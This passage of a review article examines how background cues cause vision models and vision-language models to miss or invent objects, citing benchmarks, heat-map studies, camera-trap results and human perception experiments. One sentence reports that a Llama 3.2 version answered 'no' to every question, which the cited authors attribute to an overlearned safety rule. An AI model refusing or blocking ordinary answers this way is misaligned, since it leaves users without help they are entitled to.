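| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 85.1% | 73.4% | 8.3% | 44.9% |

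The 13.4% for GPT-5 follows from its overall accuracy. The paper's separate figure for "no" questions would give 11.4%, but that figure doesn't fit the other results and is probably a misprint.

Models with similar accuracy make very different errors. GPT-5 mostly misses objects, while Grounding DINO, at this threshold, mostly reports objects that aren't there. One version of Llama 3.2 answered "no" to every question, which Li and colleagues attribute to a safety rule it had learned too strongly. But in SpurLens, the instruction-tuned version recognised 95% of objects when their cues were present, so the choice of version or prompt may be a simpler explanation.

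ORIC's objects are also smaller than POPE's, with 45% in the smallest size group compared with 28%, but this explains only a small part of the difference in GPT-5's results. GPT-5 found about 16 percentage points fewer of the objects in ORIC than in POPE. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, GPT-5 would find only about 3 points fewer of its objects. GPT-5 also did worse on ORIC within every size group, finding 84% of large objects compared with 94% in POPE, and dropping 17 points for medium objects and 10 for small ones.

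A better comparison uses the same procedure but picks the objects at random. GPT-5 then missed 18.5% of the objects present and falsely reported 3.9% of those absent. Its misses rose to 28.1% when the present objects were ones it had rated unlikely, and its false reports rose to 15.6% when the absent objects were plausible. For Qwen3-VL-8B, misses rose from 17.1% to 25.7% and false reports from 2.9% to 16.1%.

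The scene probably accounts for much of this increase, but not necessarily all of it. A sheep could plausibly appear alongside a cow, but it also looks rather like one. CLIP's score doesn't separate plausibility in the scene from visual resemblance, so a model could answer "yes" because it mistook the cow for a sheep, even if the field had no effect on its answer.

Li and colleagues also ran a small test that changed the questions but kept the photographs. They took 50 questions from POPE and replaced the object in each with one that conflicted with the scene, such as a vehicle instead of a bat on a baseball field. GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 96 to 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones. Because the images are identical, the researchers conclude that visual difficulty can't explain the drop. But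 the vehicle is in a different part of the image from the bat, and it may be tiny or half hidden. They also wrote the new questions by hand, and the same models did much better on the 2,000 questions that the automatic procedure chose.

For each of the three best models, they then examined 100 questions that the model got wrong in all four wordings. They say that expectations from the whole scene dominate these errors, but they put only 23 to 25 of the 100 in that category. Another 14 to 19 involved objects that often occur together, and 8 to 11 involved a set with a member missing, such as a knife with no fork beside it. The three categories cover 50 of the 100 errors for each model and leave the other half unexplained.

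### When the object has been removed

A more direct test of phantom objects is to remove the object from a photograph and ask the model about it again. Hosseini and colleagues did this in three open models by deleting the image patches that contained the object before the model processed them. This avoids leaving a black silhouette, which might itself identify the object. When they asked Qwen2-VL if anything was wrong with a picture of a howler monkey, it reported nothing after the monkey's patches were deleted, but it did report a black cut-out of the monkey.

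The models still reported the deleted object 35% to 40% of the time in COCO photographs with a strong cue, compared with 15% to 16% in those without it. The researchers deleted objects the same way in both groups, so damage to the picture can't easily explain the difference. But they again selected the cue with the largest gap, so the true effect is probably smaller.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports even higher rates. Its main subject is a training method for reducing these errors, but it first measures them in models without that training. One measurement divides photographs into four groups, according to whether they contain the object and whether they contain its cue:

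| Model | Correct over all four groups | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 47.5% |

These scores don't identify the worst group, so they can't show whether a model mostly missed objects that appeared without their cues or reported absent objects because the cues were present. A separate test measures only the second error. The untreated model answered "yes" 61.2% of the time when the object was masked out, 64.8% when the hole was filled in to look natural, and 56.0% for other photographs that had the cue but not the object.

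These figures are hard to interpret because the results don't name the model or include a matching set of pictures without the cue. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything would look the same as one misled by the background. The untreated models also score surprisingly badly elsewhere in the paper. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 79.1% on one part of POPE, compared with 88.0% on POPE in ORIC. On Causal-HalBench, a test that compares original photographs with altered ones, the paper's hallucination rates for the three models are only 7.4% to 12.9%, much closer to the SpurLens results. The 56% to 65% range therefore shows that these errors can be very common under some conditions, but it isn't a good estimate of how often a user would meet them.

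### The picture or the habits of language

Most vision-language models combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, with a language model that produces the answer. The language model has learned from a lot of text, in which suits appear with ties and feeders with birds. Even if the encoder correctly represents a feeder with no bird, the language model might answer "yes" when asked whether there is a bird, because the two words often appear together. This would be a background error caused by language rather than vision.

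A simpler language habit is to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. Hosseini and colleagues checked for this by asking the same questions about completely black images. On COCO's categories, Qwen2-VL reported an object 5.5% of the time, Llama-3.2 4.0% and LLaVA never. A general habit of answering "yes" therefore can't explain most of their errors on pictures with the object deleted. But a black image has no feeder in it, so this test can't detect associations that need a scene to trigger them.

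Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that language can override vision in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*. They asked models to fill a gap in a sentence, first without the picture and then with it. In one example, the sentence is about women playing something on a beach, and a model might guess "volleyball". In the picture, the women are playing football and the men are playing volleyball.

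They looked at cases where the guess from the text alone was wrong, and separated those in which the picture corrected it from those in which the model kept the wrong word. They also asked each model simple questions about the picture. These are the scores for the cases in which it kept the wrong word:

| Model | Is football being played? | Who is playing what? | Rejects the wrong pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
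| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% | 87.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% | 88.6% | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 29.7% |

The models had usually recognised the football and linked it to the women, yet they still completed the sentence with "volleyball". This resembles GPT-4o's reply about the ties. The low scores in the last column are partly ambiguous, because the right answer is "no" there and "yes" for the other questions. A model that tends to agree with any question would produce the same pattern. But the models rejected the wrong pairing 53% to 61% of the time when the picture had corrected their guess, so a fixed tendency to agree does not fully explain the scores.

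Fang and colleagues also found that the more strongly a model's predictions favoured the wrong word before it received the picture, the less likely its final answer was to be right. This held for all five models they tested, including a larger version of Gemma 3. But the sentences in their test supply much of the misleading context in words. A question such as "Is there a tie in the image?" supplies almost none, so language probably has less influence in that kind of test.

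ORIC's "yes" questions are closer to ordinary object detection. GPT-5 chose them from the names of other objects, without access to the picture, so expectations based on language favour the wrong answer, "no". Compared with questions about random objects, they increased misses by about 9 points for Qwen3-VL, 12 for InternVL3 and 18.5 for Emu3. A language habit would produce this increase, but so would a purely visual association, because the same objects appear together in both text and photographs.

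The two detectors return boxes and don't compose an answer in words. When Li and colleagues replaced random absent objects with plausible ones, Grounding DINO's false reports rose from 14.5% to 47.0%. A system can therefore make this error without generating text. However, some of the increase may come from objects that look alike, as with the cow and the sheep.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether Qwen2-VL's vision encoder contributes to the model's bias. They averaged the encoder's output over the whole picture and trained a simple classifier on it to recognise each of 15 kinds of object. This classifier, which has no language model, did 8 points worse on average when the things that usually appear with the object were missing, a slightly larger drop than the full model's. They conclude that the bias exists within the encoder. But an average over the whole picture includes the background,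 and the classifier could have learned to use it from its own training photographs. The test shows that the encoder's output contains background cues, as any good description of a scene would, but not that the full model's errors start there.

Rewording the question didn't remove the problem either. When the researchers warned Qwen2-VL about the strongest cue for each object, its rate of false reports on Spurious ImageNet fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but the gap for present objects grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points. Asking LLaVA to describe the picture carefully and beware of misleading backgrounds raised its rate of false reports from 12.5% to 24.6%. This may be because a longer answer gives the model more of its own words to build on, but the experiment didn't test that.

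The errors also occur without yes-or-no questions. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL only to describe COCO photographs in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of photographs with a strong cue and 1.4% of those without one.

Removing the background while keeping the question the same should show how much the picture contributes. Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) did this with a different task, counting. They tested leading models of the time on altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. The models counted correctly only 17.05% of the time on average, and removing the background improved accuracy by 21.09 points.

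The background affects the answer in this test, since the words of the question don't change. But the wrong answer, three stripes, seems to come from what the model learned about the logo in training. The surroundings may make the brand easier to recognise, so that the model gives the number it learned instead of counting. Vo and colleagues also found that counting accuracy rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still.

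## Cases found by inspecting trained models or by using them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers thought the scene might matter, changed it and measured the effect. Some of the best-known examples of background cues were instead found when researchers examined a trained model to learn what its answers depended on, or when users noticed strange mistakes. These cases can reveal cues that nobody would have thought to test, such as a copyright notice in the corner of a photograph. But they are weak evidence of cause unless someone also changed the suspected cue and ran the model again.

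### How a heat map works

The usual tool for inspecting an image classifier is a heat map, which colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the score for a class. If the brightest area for "dog" lies over the kennel, the kennel may be a background cue. But there are several ways to calculate that contribution, and they can give different maps of the same decision.

The simplest method uses the gradient to calculate, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Training uses the same mathematics to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

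Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, instead divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works back through the network. In its basic form, each neuron passes its share of the score to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a neuron has a share of 0.8 and got three quarters of its input from a neuron that responds to kennel roofs and a quarter from one that responds to ears. Those two neurons then receive 0.6 and 0.2. At the end of this process every pixel has a relevance R, and the relevances add up to the model's score f:

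R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … = f

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with gradient maps on a network that plays the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradient map highlighted the area around it, where a ball would have changed the network's prediction most. Both maps are correct, but they measure slightly different things, which is easy to forget when looking at only one of them.

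A method called LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, covers different combinations of them, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight, and shows the patches with the largest weights. LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works on any classifier.

### The husky in the snow

The best-known example of a background cue comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled a husky standing in snow "wolf", and LIME showed that the snow had influenced the prediction most.

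The researchers had deliberately built the classifier to rely on snow. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple logistic regression, and its input came from an early layer of Google's Inception network. Early layers mostly represent edges, colours and small patterns, so the snow was probably much easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

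The researchers tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

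Almost half the students suspected the background before they saw any explanation. The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing an explanation, and repeating the questions might have been enough to make some students more suspicious.

The husky and wolf case shows only that a classifier will use snow when snow is enough to separate the classes in its training data. It does not show that an ordinary network, trained on thousands of photographs, confuses huskies with wolves. Some retellings blur this distinction. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the case as an Inception network's reliance on snow, although Inception only supplied the input for a small classifier.

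*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a different doubt about the importance of the snow, because it found that the explanation changed with the colour used to cover each patch. LIME used the patch's own average colour, which for snow is off-white, so a photograph with its snow "hidden" still seems to have snow in it. The criticism of the map is fair, but replacing snow with something that looks like snow should make it appear less important than it is. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 extra photographs is better evidence that it used snow, because it does not depend on the map.

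### The horse and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a cue that nobody had planted when they examined two classifiers for the 20 categories of the PASCAL VOC challenge. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patterns of light and dark across the picture. The two were about equally good at finding photographs with horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

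The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest over a small line of text in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The photographs came from Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the challenge's organisers and participants did not notice the tags for many years.

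The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. Its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network.

This is the most convincing of the inspection cases because the edits changed only a small corner of the picture, left the horse untouched, and still produced both a missed horse and a false positive. The paper shows the edits on selected examples, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

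The tag also can't fully explain the classifier's good score. If only a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, a classifier that relied on tags alone would find only a fifth of the horses. To look for other strategies, the researchers grouped the heat maps of all the horse pictures by similarity, a method they call spectral relevance analysis. The maps fell into four groups, which highlighted a horse and rider, a tag in an upright photograph, a tag in a wide photograph, or the hurdles and other equipment of a riding competition. Hurdles are more like the background cues that might cause errors in a working detector than tags are, because hurdles do tend to appear with horses.

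The same classifier identified boats mainly by water at the bottom of the picture and used sky in the upper corners as evidence of an aeroplane. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the neural network still responded to the outline of the ship. This may be partly because the Fisher vector classifier calculates separate summaries for eight areas of the picture, which makes a cue that always appears in the same area easy to learn. The researchers also blame the small and repetitive training set.

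The neural network had learned its own unusual cue, the padding added to photographs of aeroplanes. It needed square pictures, so the developers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the edge, which usually produced strips of plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing this cue. They found it only when they grouped the maps automatically. Changing the way the edges were filled then had a strong effect on the network's output.

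### When nobody suspects the cue

The strips of blue suggest that a person can look at a heat map that highlights a background cue and not notice the cue. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by planting cues in the training data, so they knew what the right explanation was.

The researchers used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. In each set, they added a cue to one class: a short text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background. They then added the cue to pictures of other classes. If this changed more than 85% of a model's answers to the cue's class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. They used models below 10% as normal ones.

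The heat maps usually highlighted a visible cue in the test picture when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. The researchers measured how similar each map was to an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 is very similar. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map scored 0.71 with the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 with the normal model. An engineer who saw a bright tag on such a map would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model was using it. Text has sharp edges and high contrast, which may cause this kind of map to highlight it whether or not the model uses it.

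The blurred background was harder to detect, and none of the heat maps revealed it reliably. If the test picture contained no cue, the maps could not show one. The maps of normal and cue-reliant models still differed somewhat on such pictures, but someone inspecting a single model has no normal model to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". Some participants had a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. Some got no explanation. Others got a heat map, a ranking of the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, or the results of a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept chosen by the user. The table gives the median ratings:

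| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with cue, no warning | Model with cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked for people without a warning. That seems slightly too harsh, because the heat maps lowered the median rating of the bad model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a person who is undecided about a faulty model may still use it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the model, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept in advance.

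This result is much less encouraging than the one for wolves and huskies, probably because people readily think of snow as a cue.

### Hospital markers on X-rays

The planted tag imitates a problem in real medical images. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The token's position varied slightly between hospitals, so it helped to identify the hospital, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

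Recognising the hospital from its metal token is a plausible shortcut. Suppose half the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and only a twentieth of those from another. A model that recognised the hospital could predict pneumonia fairly well without using anything in the lungs. But a heat map may highlight a small, sharp-edged object such as a metal token even if the model does not rely on it. Covering the token, or moving it to the other hospital's position, would be a better test. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital would not show that the model had relied on the token, since the patients, the machines and the doctors' labels would also be different.

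Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found that a model for hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Medical equipment in an image can also result from the diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a model could learn that a drain means a collapsed lung. It would then do well on patients who had already been treated and might miss those who still needed treatment. Measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without a drain would reveal this problem, which an overall figure would hide.

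### Removing one patch at a time

A newer method avoids some of the weaknesses of heat maps. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, made use of the way a transformer divides an image into patches, 196 of them in the model they studied. The model can process a picture with a patch missing, so nothing has to fill the hole, and the problem of snow-coloured snow doesn't arise. They removed each patch in turn and recorded its influence:

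influence of a patch = confidence with all patches − confidence without that patch

Confidence here means the model's confidence in the correct class. They then used two ratios to compare the patches outside the object's box with those inside it. The first divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside, and the second does the same with the average influence. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings had more influence than the object.

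They tested three classifiers with the same design but different training on photographs from ImageNet. These are the results for the one trained on labelled pictures in the ordinary way. "Hard pictures" are those that at least one of the three classifiers got wrong:

| Patches in the object's box | Largest influence, easy pictures | Average influence, easy pictures | Largest influence, hard pictures | Average influence, hard pictures |
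|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 1.63 | 0.51 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that small objects come with stronger background cues and that the ratio of largest influences is better for finding these cues. The first conclusion agrees with the experiments on toothbrushes and shrunken objects, but the two ratios don't strongly support it because they move in opposite directions for easy pictures. As the object in these pictures gets smaller, the most influential background patch matters more relative to the object, while the average background patch matters less.

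Chance may explain part of the pattern in the largest influences. When a box covers at most 40 patches, at least 156 lie outside it. The largest of 156 random numbers will usually be bigger than the largest of 40, so this ratio would tend to be high for small objects even if the influences were random.

For pictures that all three models got right, the classes with the highest ratios include ping-pong balls, ice hockey pucks and the space bar of a keyboard. A ping-pong ball may fit inside a single patch, and the player, table and bat are better evidence of what it is. The method also picked out watermarks, more than a decade after the horse photographs. But a high ratio sometimes only reflects how the annotators drew the box. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, they marked only a few of the plants, so the rest of the field counted as background.

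Influence, as the paper defines it, measures support for the correct class, so it doesn't directly show what led the model to misclassify a picture.

Removing single patches is better at detecting reliance on watermarks than on scenery. If a lawn covers 100 patches and one is removed, the other 99 still show grass, so the model's confidence may hardly change even if the model relies entirely on grass. The method could miss the kind of cue that the background-swapping experiments found. Removing the whole lawn at once would test for reliance on grass.

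### Pictures generated backwards from a detector

The inspection methods above mostly concern classifiers. Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, examined detectors. They chose a score that the detector produces and changed the picture to raise it.

Researchers picked one anchor, a preset box that a detector uses as a starting point, and adjusted the pixels step by step to increase the detector's confidence that it contained a particular object, such as a dog. They placed no requirement on the rest of the picture. A dog appeared in the box, in the smeared and repetitive style of such images, and other objects appeared around it. A bed and a couch formed below dogs and cats, broccoli near a carrot, and a potted plant near a couch.

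To check their impression, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each category from different random starting points, ran the detector on them, and counted the other objects it reported with a confidence above 0.5. Surfboards appeared in most of the pictures generated for people. People appeared in more than a fifth of the pictures generated for beds, but beds rarely appeared in those generated for people, which makes sense because photographs show people in many other places. Surfboards and boats consistently appeared below people, and birds and umbrellas above them.

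Apart from some smoothing of the image, the procedure was designed only to raise the score for one object. If a bed formed below a dog, bed-like pixels there presumably helped to raise the "dog" score. This is direct evidence that these detectors had learned which objects go together. The surfboard results are consistent with those from photographs in which hiding people reduced detection of snowboards and skis.

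These images are weaker evidence about real photographs, because they look nothing like photographs and the same detector that shaped the "bed" also labelled it as one. Cao and Johnson say only that detectors probably use this context for recognition. They could have tested this by painting out the bed and measuring how far the score for the dog fell. Even a large fall would not show how much the bed matters when it appears with a real dog, whose appearance is much clearer.

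In the generated images, context also varied with object size. Small dogs appeared with people, and small cars with roads or houses, while very large objects appeared as loose collections of parts with little around them.

### Sheep, cows and a crisp packet

Users also find errors without any of these tools. Janelle Shane, the optics researcher who wrote the Nautilus article about phantom sheep, zoomed in on one of the empty landscapes and checked every speck for sheep. In another, she knew there were sheep nearby but outside the picture. She reports that Microsoft's tagger tagged every landscape of this type as containing sheep, though she doesn't say how many she tried.

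Shane also asked people on Twitter for photographs of sheep in unusual places. Image models labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds. She mostly used NeuralTalk2 for these photographs, not the Microsoft tagger, so the tagger that reported absent sheep may not have misnamed real ones.

Her explanation is that the model had learned to treat green hillsides as part of what "sheep" means. This is probably right for the empty fields, since there was little else in the picture to cause the error. It is less certain for the misnamed animals, because a sheep in someone's arms is also in an odd pose and partly hidden, which could also have caused the errors. People were also sending in amusing failures, so they had no reason to send a picture of a sheep in a kitchen that the model had labelled correctly.

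*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a similar example with cows. A commercial tagger from Clarifai labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another cow by the sea the closest label was "mammal". The three photographs show different cows and serve as an illustration at the start of the paper rather than as an experiment. Bell and Wang nevertheless cite the paper, through a later one, for the often repeated example of a classifier that confuses cows with camels because of the colour of the ground.

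In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a student after a school's AI camera system flagged his crisp packet as a possible gun. Background could have contributed, for example if the system had learned to associate weapons with a certain posture or with poor light. But the packet's shape, its shine or the way he held it could explain the alarm just as well. Without an analysis of the picture, we can't tell which was responsible. The simplest check would be to keep the same packet and hand position and change the surroundings.

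The oldest story of this kind is unverified and should count for even less. In it, a neural network that the army trained to spot hidden tanks learned instead to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because of when the photographs were taken. People have told the story for decades, in several versions that disagree on the details. It illustrates the problem well but shouldn't serve as evidence.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

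The main experiment in the paper by Beery, Van Horn and Perona is the best evidence here from conditions close to everyday use. It uses images from camera traps, which biologists fix in place to photograph passing animals. Heat or movement triggers the shutter, so no photographer chooses a typical scene. Each camera photographs the same background for months, so a model can become very familiar with it.

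The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites and tested it at the same ones on different days. They also tested it at nine sites that it had not trained on. The animals came from the same 15 classes, such as coyotes, bobcats and birds. They then repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to the box around the animal. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

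| Input | Familiar sites | New sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points |
| Crop, any correct picture in a burst counts | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 points |

These cameras often take several pictures in a burst. The last row counts a burst as correct if the classifier gets any picture in it right, which is generous, because a biologist wouldn't know which of the classifier's answers to believe.

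The classifier made more than twice as many errors on whole pictures from new sites as on those from the sites it was trained on. Background probably explains part of this. Each site had its own mix of species, so if one camera recorded mostly coyotes, the classifier could have used the bushes and rocks there to predict "coyote" on the test days too. At a new site that cue would be missing, or similar bushes might lead the classifier to predict the wrong animal.

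Cropping removes most of the bushes and rocks, and it roughly halved the gap in percentage points. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because cropping also makes the animal larger in the classifier's input, and errors fell at familiar sites as well. In relative terms, the gap grew from a 115% increase in errors to 140%, so something other than the wider scene must contribute. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and the distance and viewing angle changed from site to site. A box around an animal also contains some background in the corners.

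Detectors coped better with new sites than classifiers did, according to the paper, as their training on empty regions would suggest.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses when a model is used in a new region. They blame both the changed backgrounds and species the model has never seen. Researchers still use the pictures from the Southwest to study this problem. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the African savanna, and lists bad light, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and extreme close-ups among the things that make the pictures difficult.

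Camera traps could provide a cleaner test of whether a model relies on the background. Wind and rising heat often trigger them when no animal is there, so each site has empty pictures taken by the same camera and in the same light as its animal pictures. Researchers could count how often a model detects a coyote in empty pictures from sites where coyotes are common, and compare that with the rate at sites where coyotes are rare. They could also paste the same coyote into empty pictures from both kinds of site.

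## How scenes affect what people see

People also use context to recognise objects. When they see a picture for only a fraction of a second, they name a sofa in a living room more reliably than one in a street. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly by showing pictures very briefly, because people who have time to examine a clear picture tend to identify almost everything correctly.

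In the best-known experiments, people see a picture for 80 to 150 milliseconds. This is too short for a second look, since the eyes usually rest on one spot for about 300 milliseconds. A mask, such as a jumble of lines or scrambled pieces of other pictures, then replaces the picture so that people can't keep examining its afterimage.

### Drawings of objects in the wrong place

In *The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects*, Palmer (1975) showed people a line drawing of a scene for two seconds and then briefly flashed an object without any background. People named the object correctly more often after a fitting scene than after no scene, and least often after an unfitting one. Yao (2011) points out in *The Scene Superiority Effect* that, because the scene and the object never appeared together, the scene may have helped people guess the object rather than see it.

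For *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) drew 42 objects on clear sheets and laid them over 17 background drawings, including a kitchen, a farm and a street, to make 247 pictures. Some objects were in their normal places, while others broke one to three of Biederman's five relations between an object and its surroundings. For example, a fire hydrant stood in a kitchen or floated in the air.

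Each of 96 students read the name of an object and then saw a picture for 150 milliseconds. A mask followed, with a dot marking where one of the objects had been, and the student said whether that object was the one named, as it was on half the trials. The students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal places and 45.0% of those that broke at least one relation.

The 45.0% is an average over every kind of oddity, including floating and giant objects. A dog on a beach is only improbable, so the results for each relation are more useful. The researchers measured how well people could tell present objects from absent ones with a score called d′:

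d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of present objects that people reported, and the false alarm rate is the share of absent ones that they reported. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 25% becomes −0.67. A d′ of 0 means that people couldn't tell the difference at all. These are the scores for objects that broke one relation, adjusted for the object's size, its distance from the centre of the picture and how much nearby lines obscured it:

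| Broken relation | Example | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hydrant on the pavement | 16% | 1.70 |
| Probability | Hydrant in a kitchen | 15% | 1.42 |
| Support | Hydrant floating in the air | 16% | 1.24 |
| Position | Hydrant on top of a mailbox | 17% | 1.05 |
| Size | Hydrant bigger than a building | 27% | 0.61 |
| Interposition | Background showing through the hydrant | 13% | 1.77 |

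The first two rows imply that people missed about 24% of objects in normal places and 35% of those that were merely improbable. This difference of 11 percentage points comes from only 14 pictures and is about half the 20 points in the overall result.

An object that broke the scene's rules did not make it harder for people to detect the other objects in the picture. The detectors in "The Elephant in the Room" were less stable, since pasting an elephant into a picture of a room could change the labels they gave to objects elsewhere in it.

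People can also notice in a single glance that something is out of place. In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear. They recognised 88% of the violations in 150 milliseconds and wrongly reported one for 10.3% of normal objects.

### Photographs seen for 80 milliseconds

*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) reprints experiments that Davenport and Mary Potter published in 2004. They used colour photographs instead of drawings, and pasted one prominent object into each of 28 scenes. They then swapped the objects between pairs of scenes, which put a zebra in a living room and a sofa on an African plain.

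Twelve people took part in each experiment. Everyone got each scene once, half of them with the fitting object and half with the unfitting one. The picture lasted 80 milliseconds, a mask followed, and people typed what they had seen. In separate experiments they named either the object or the background:

| What people named | Fitting pair | Unfitting pair | Shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
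| Background | 70% | 54% | 68% |

The 14-point difference for objects amounts to about two more correct answers out of 14 per person. Both kinds of picture contained pasted objects, so damage from pasting can't easily explain the difference. "Noise or Signal" uses matching backgrounds as the same kind of control.

The results are better evidence that an unfitting scene hurts recognition than that a fitting one helps it. People named objects best with no scene, perhaps because an object on plain white has a clear outline. But Biederman and colleagues mention another experiment in which people detected unobscured objects slightly better in a normal scene than alone, so the benefit may depend on the pictures or the task.

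A sandcastle also resembles a beach more than a football field in colour and shape, which might affect how easily people recognise it. *The influence of scene context on object recognition* tested this with grey pictures in which the fitting and unfitting objects had similar shapes. The advantage for fitting objects remained, so similarity in colour and shape doesn't explain it.

When Davenport and Potter's participants made mistakes, they often left the answer blank or gave a vague one, such as "indoors" for a living room. They almost never named the object that would have fitted the scene. When they had to name only the object, they did this once in 168 pictures where the object didn't fit the scene.

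People reported absent objects much more often in the 1982 experiment, with an overall false alarm rate of 19.2%. They made this error more often with objects that suited the scene, such as a frying pan in a kitchen, than with objects that didn't, such as a truck. This resembles reporting a dog in an empty kennel. Reading "frying pan" before glimpsing a kitchen probably encourages the error, and Davenport and Potter gave no such hint. But their pictures always had another object in the foreground, so the single error in 168 doesn't show how people would respond to an empty scene.

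Context includes the other objects in a scene and their arrangement, as well as the background. Davenport describes work by Boyce and colleagues (1989) in which people detected objects more easily against a fitting background, whether or not the other objects in the picture also fitted. In a later experiment, Davenport (2007) found that people also named an object more accurately when it appeared with another from the same kind of setting, regardless of the background. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were correctly positioned relative to one another.

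### Seeing better or guessing better?

Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, argued that the 1982 results could come from guessing. Suppose someone reads "sofa", glimpses a scene and isn't sure what was at the marked place. It would be sensible to guess "yes" if the scene was a living room and "no" if it was a street. This person would correctly report more sofas in living rooms even if the scene had no effect on how well they could see a sofa.

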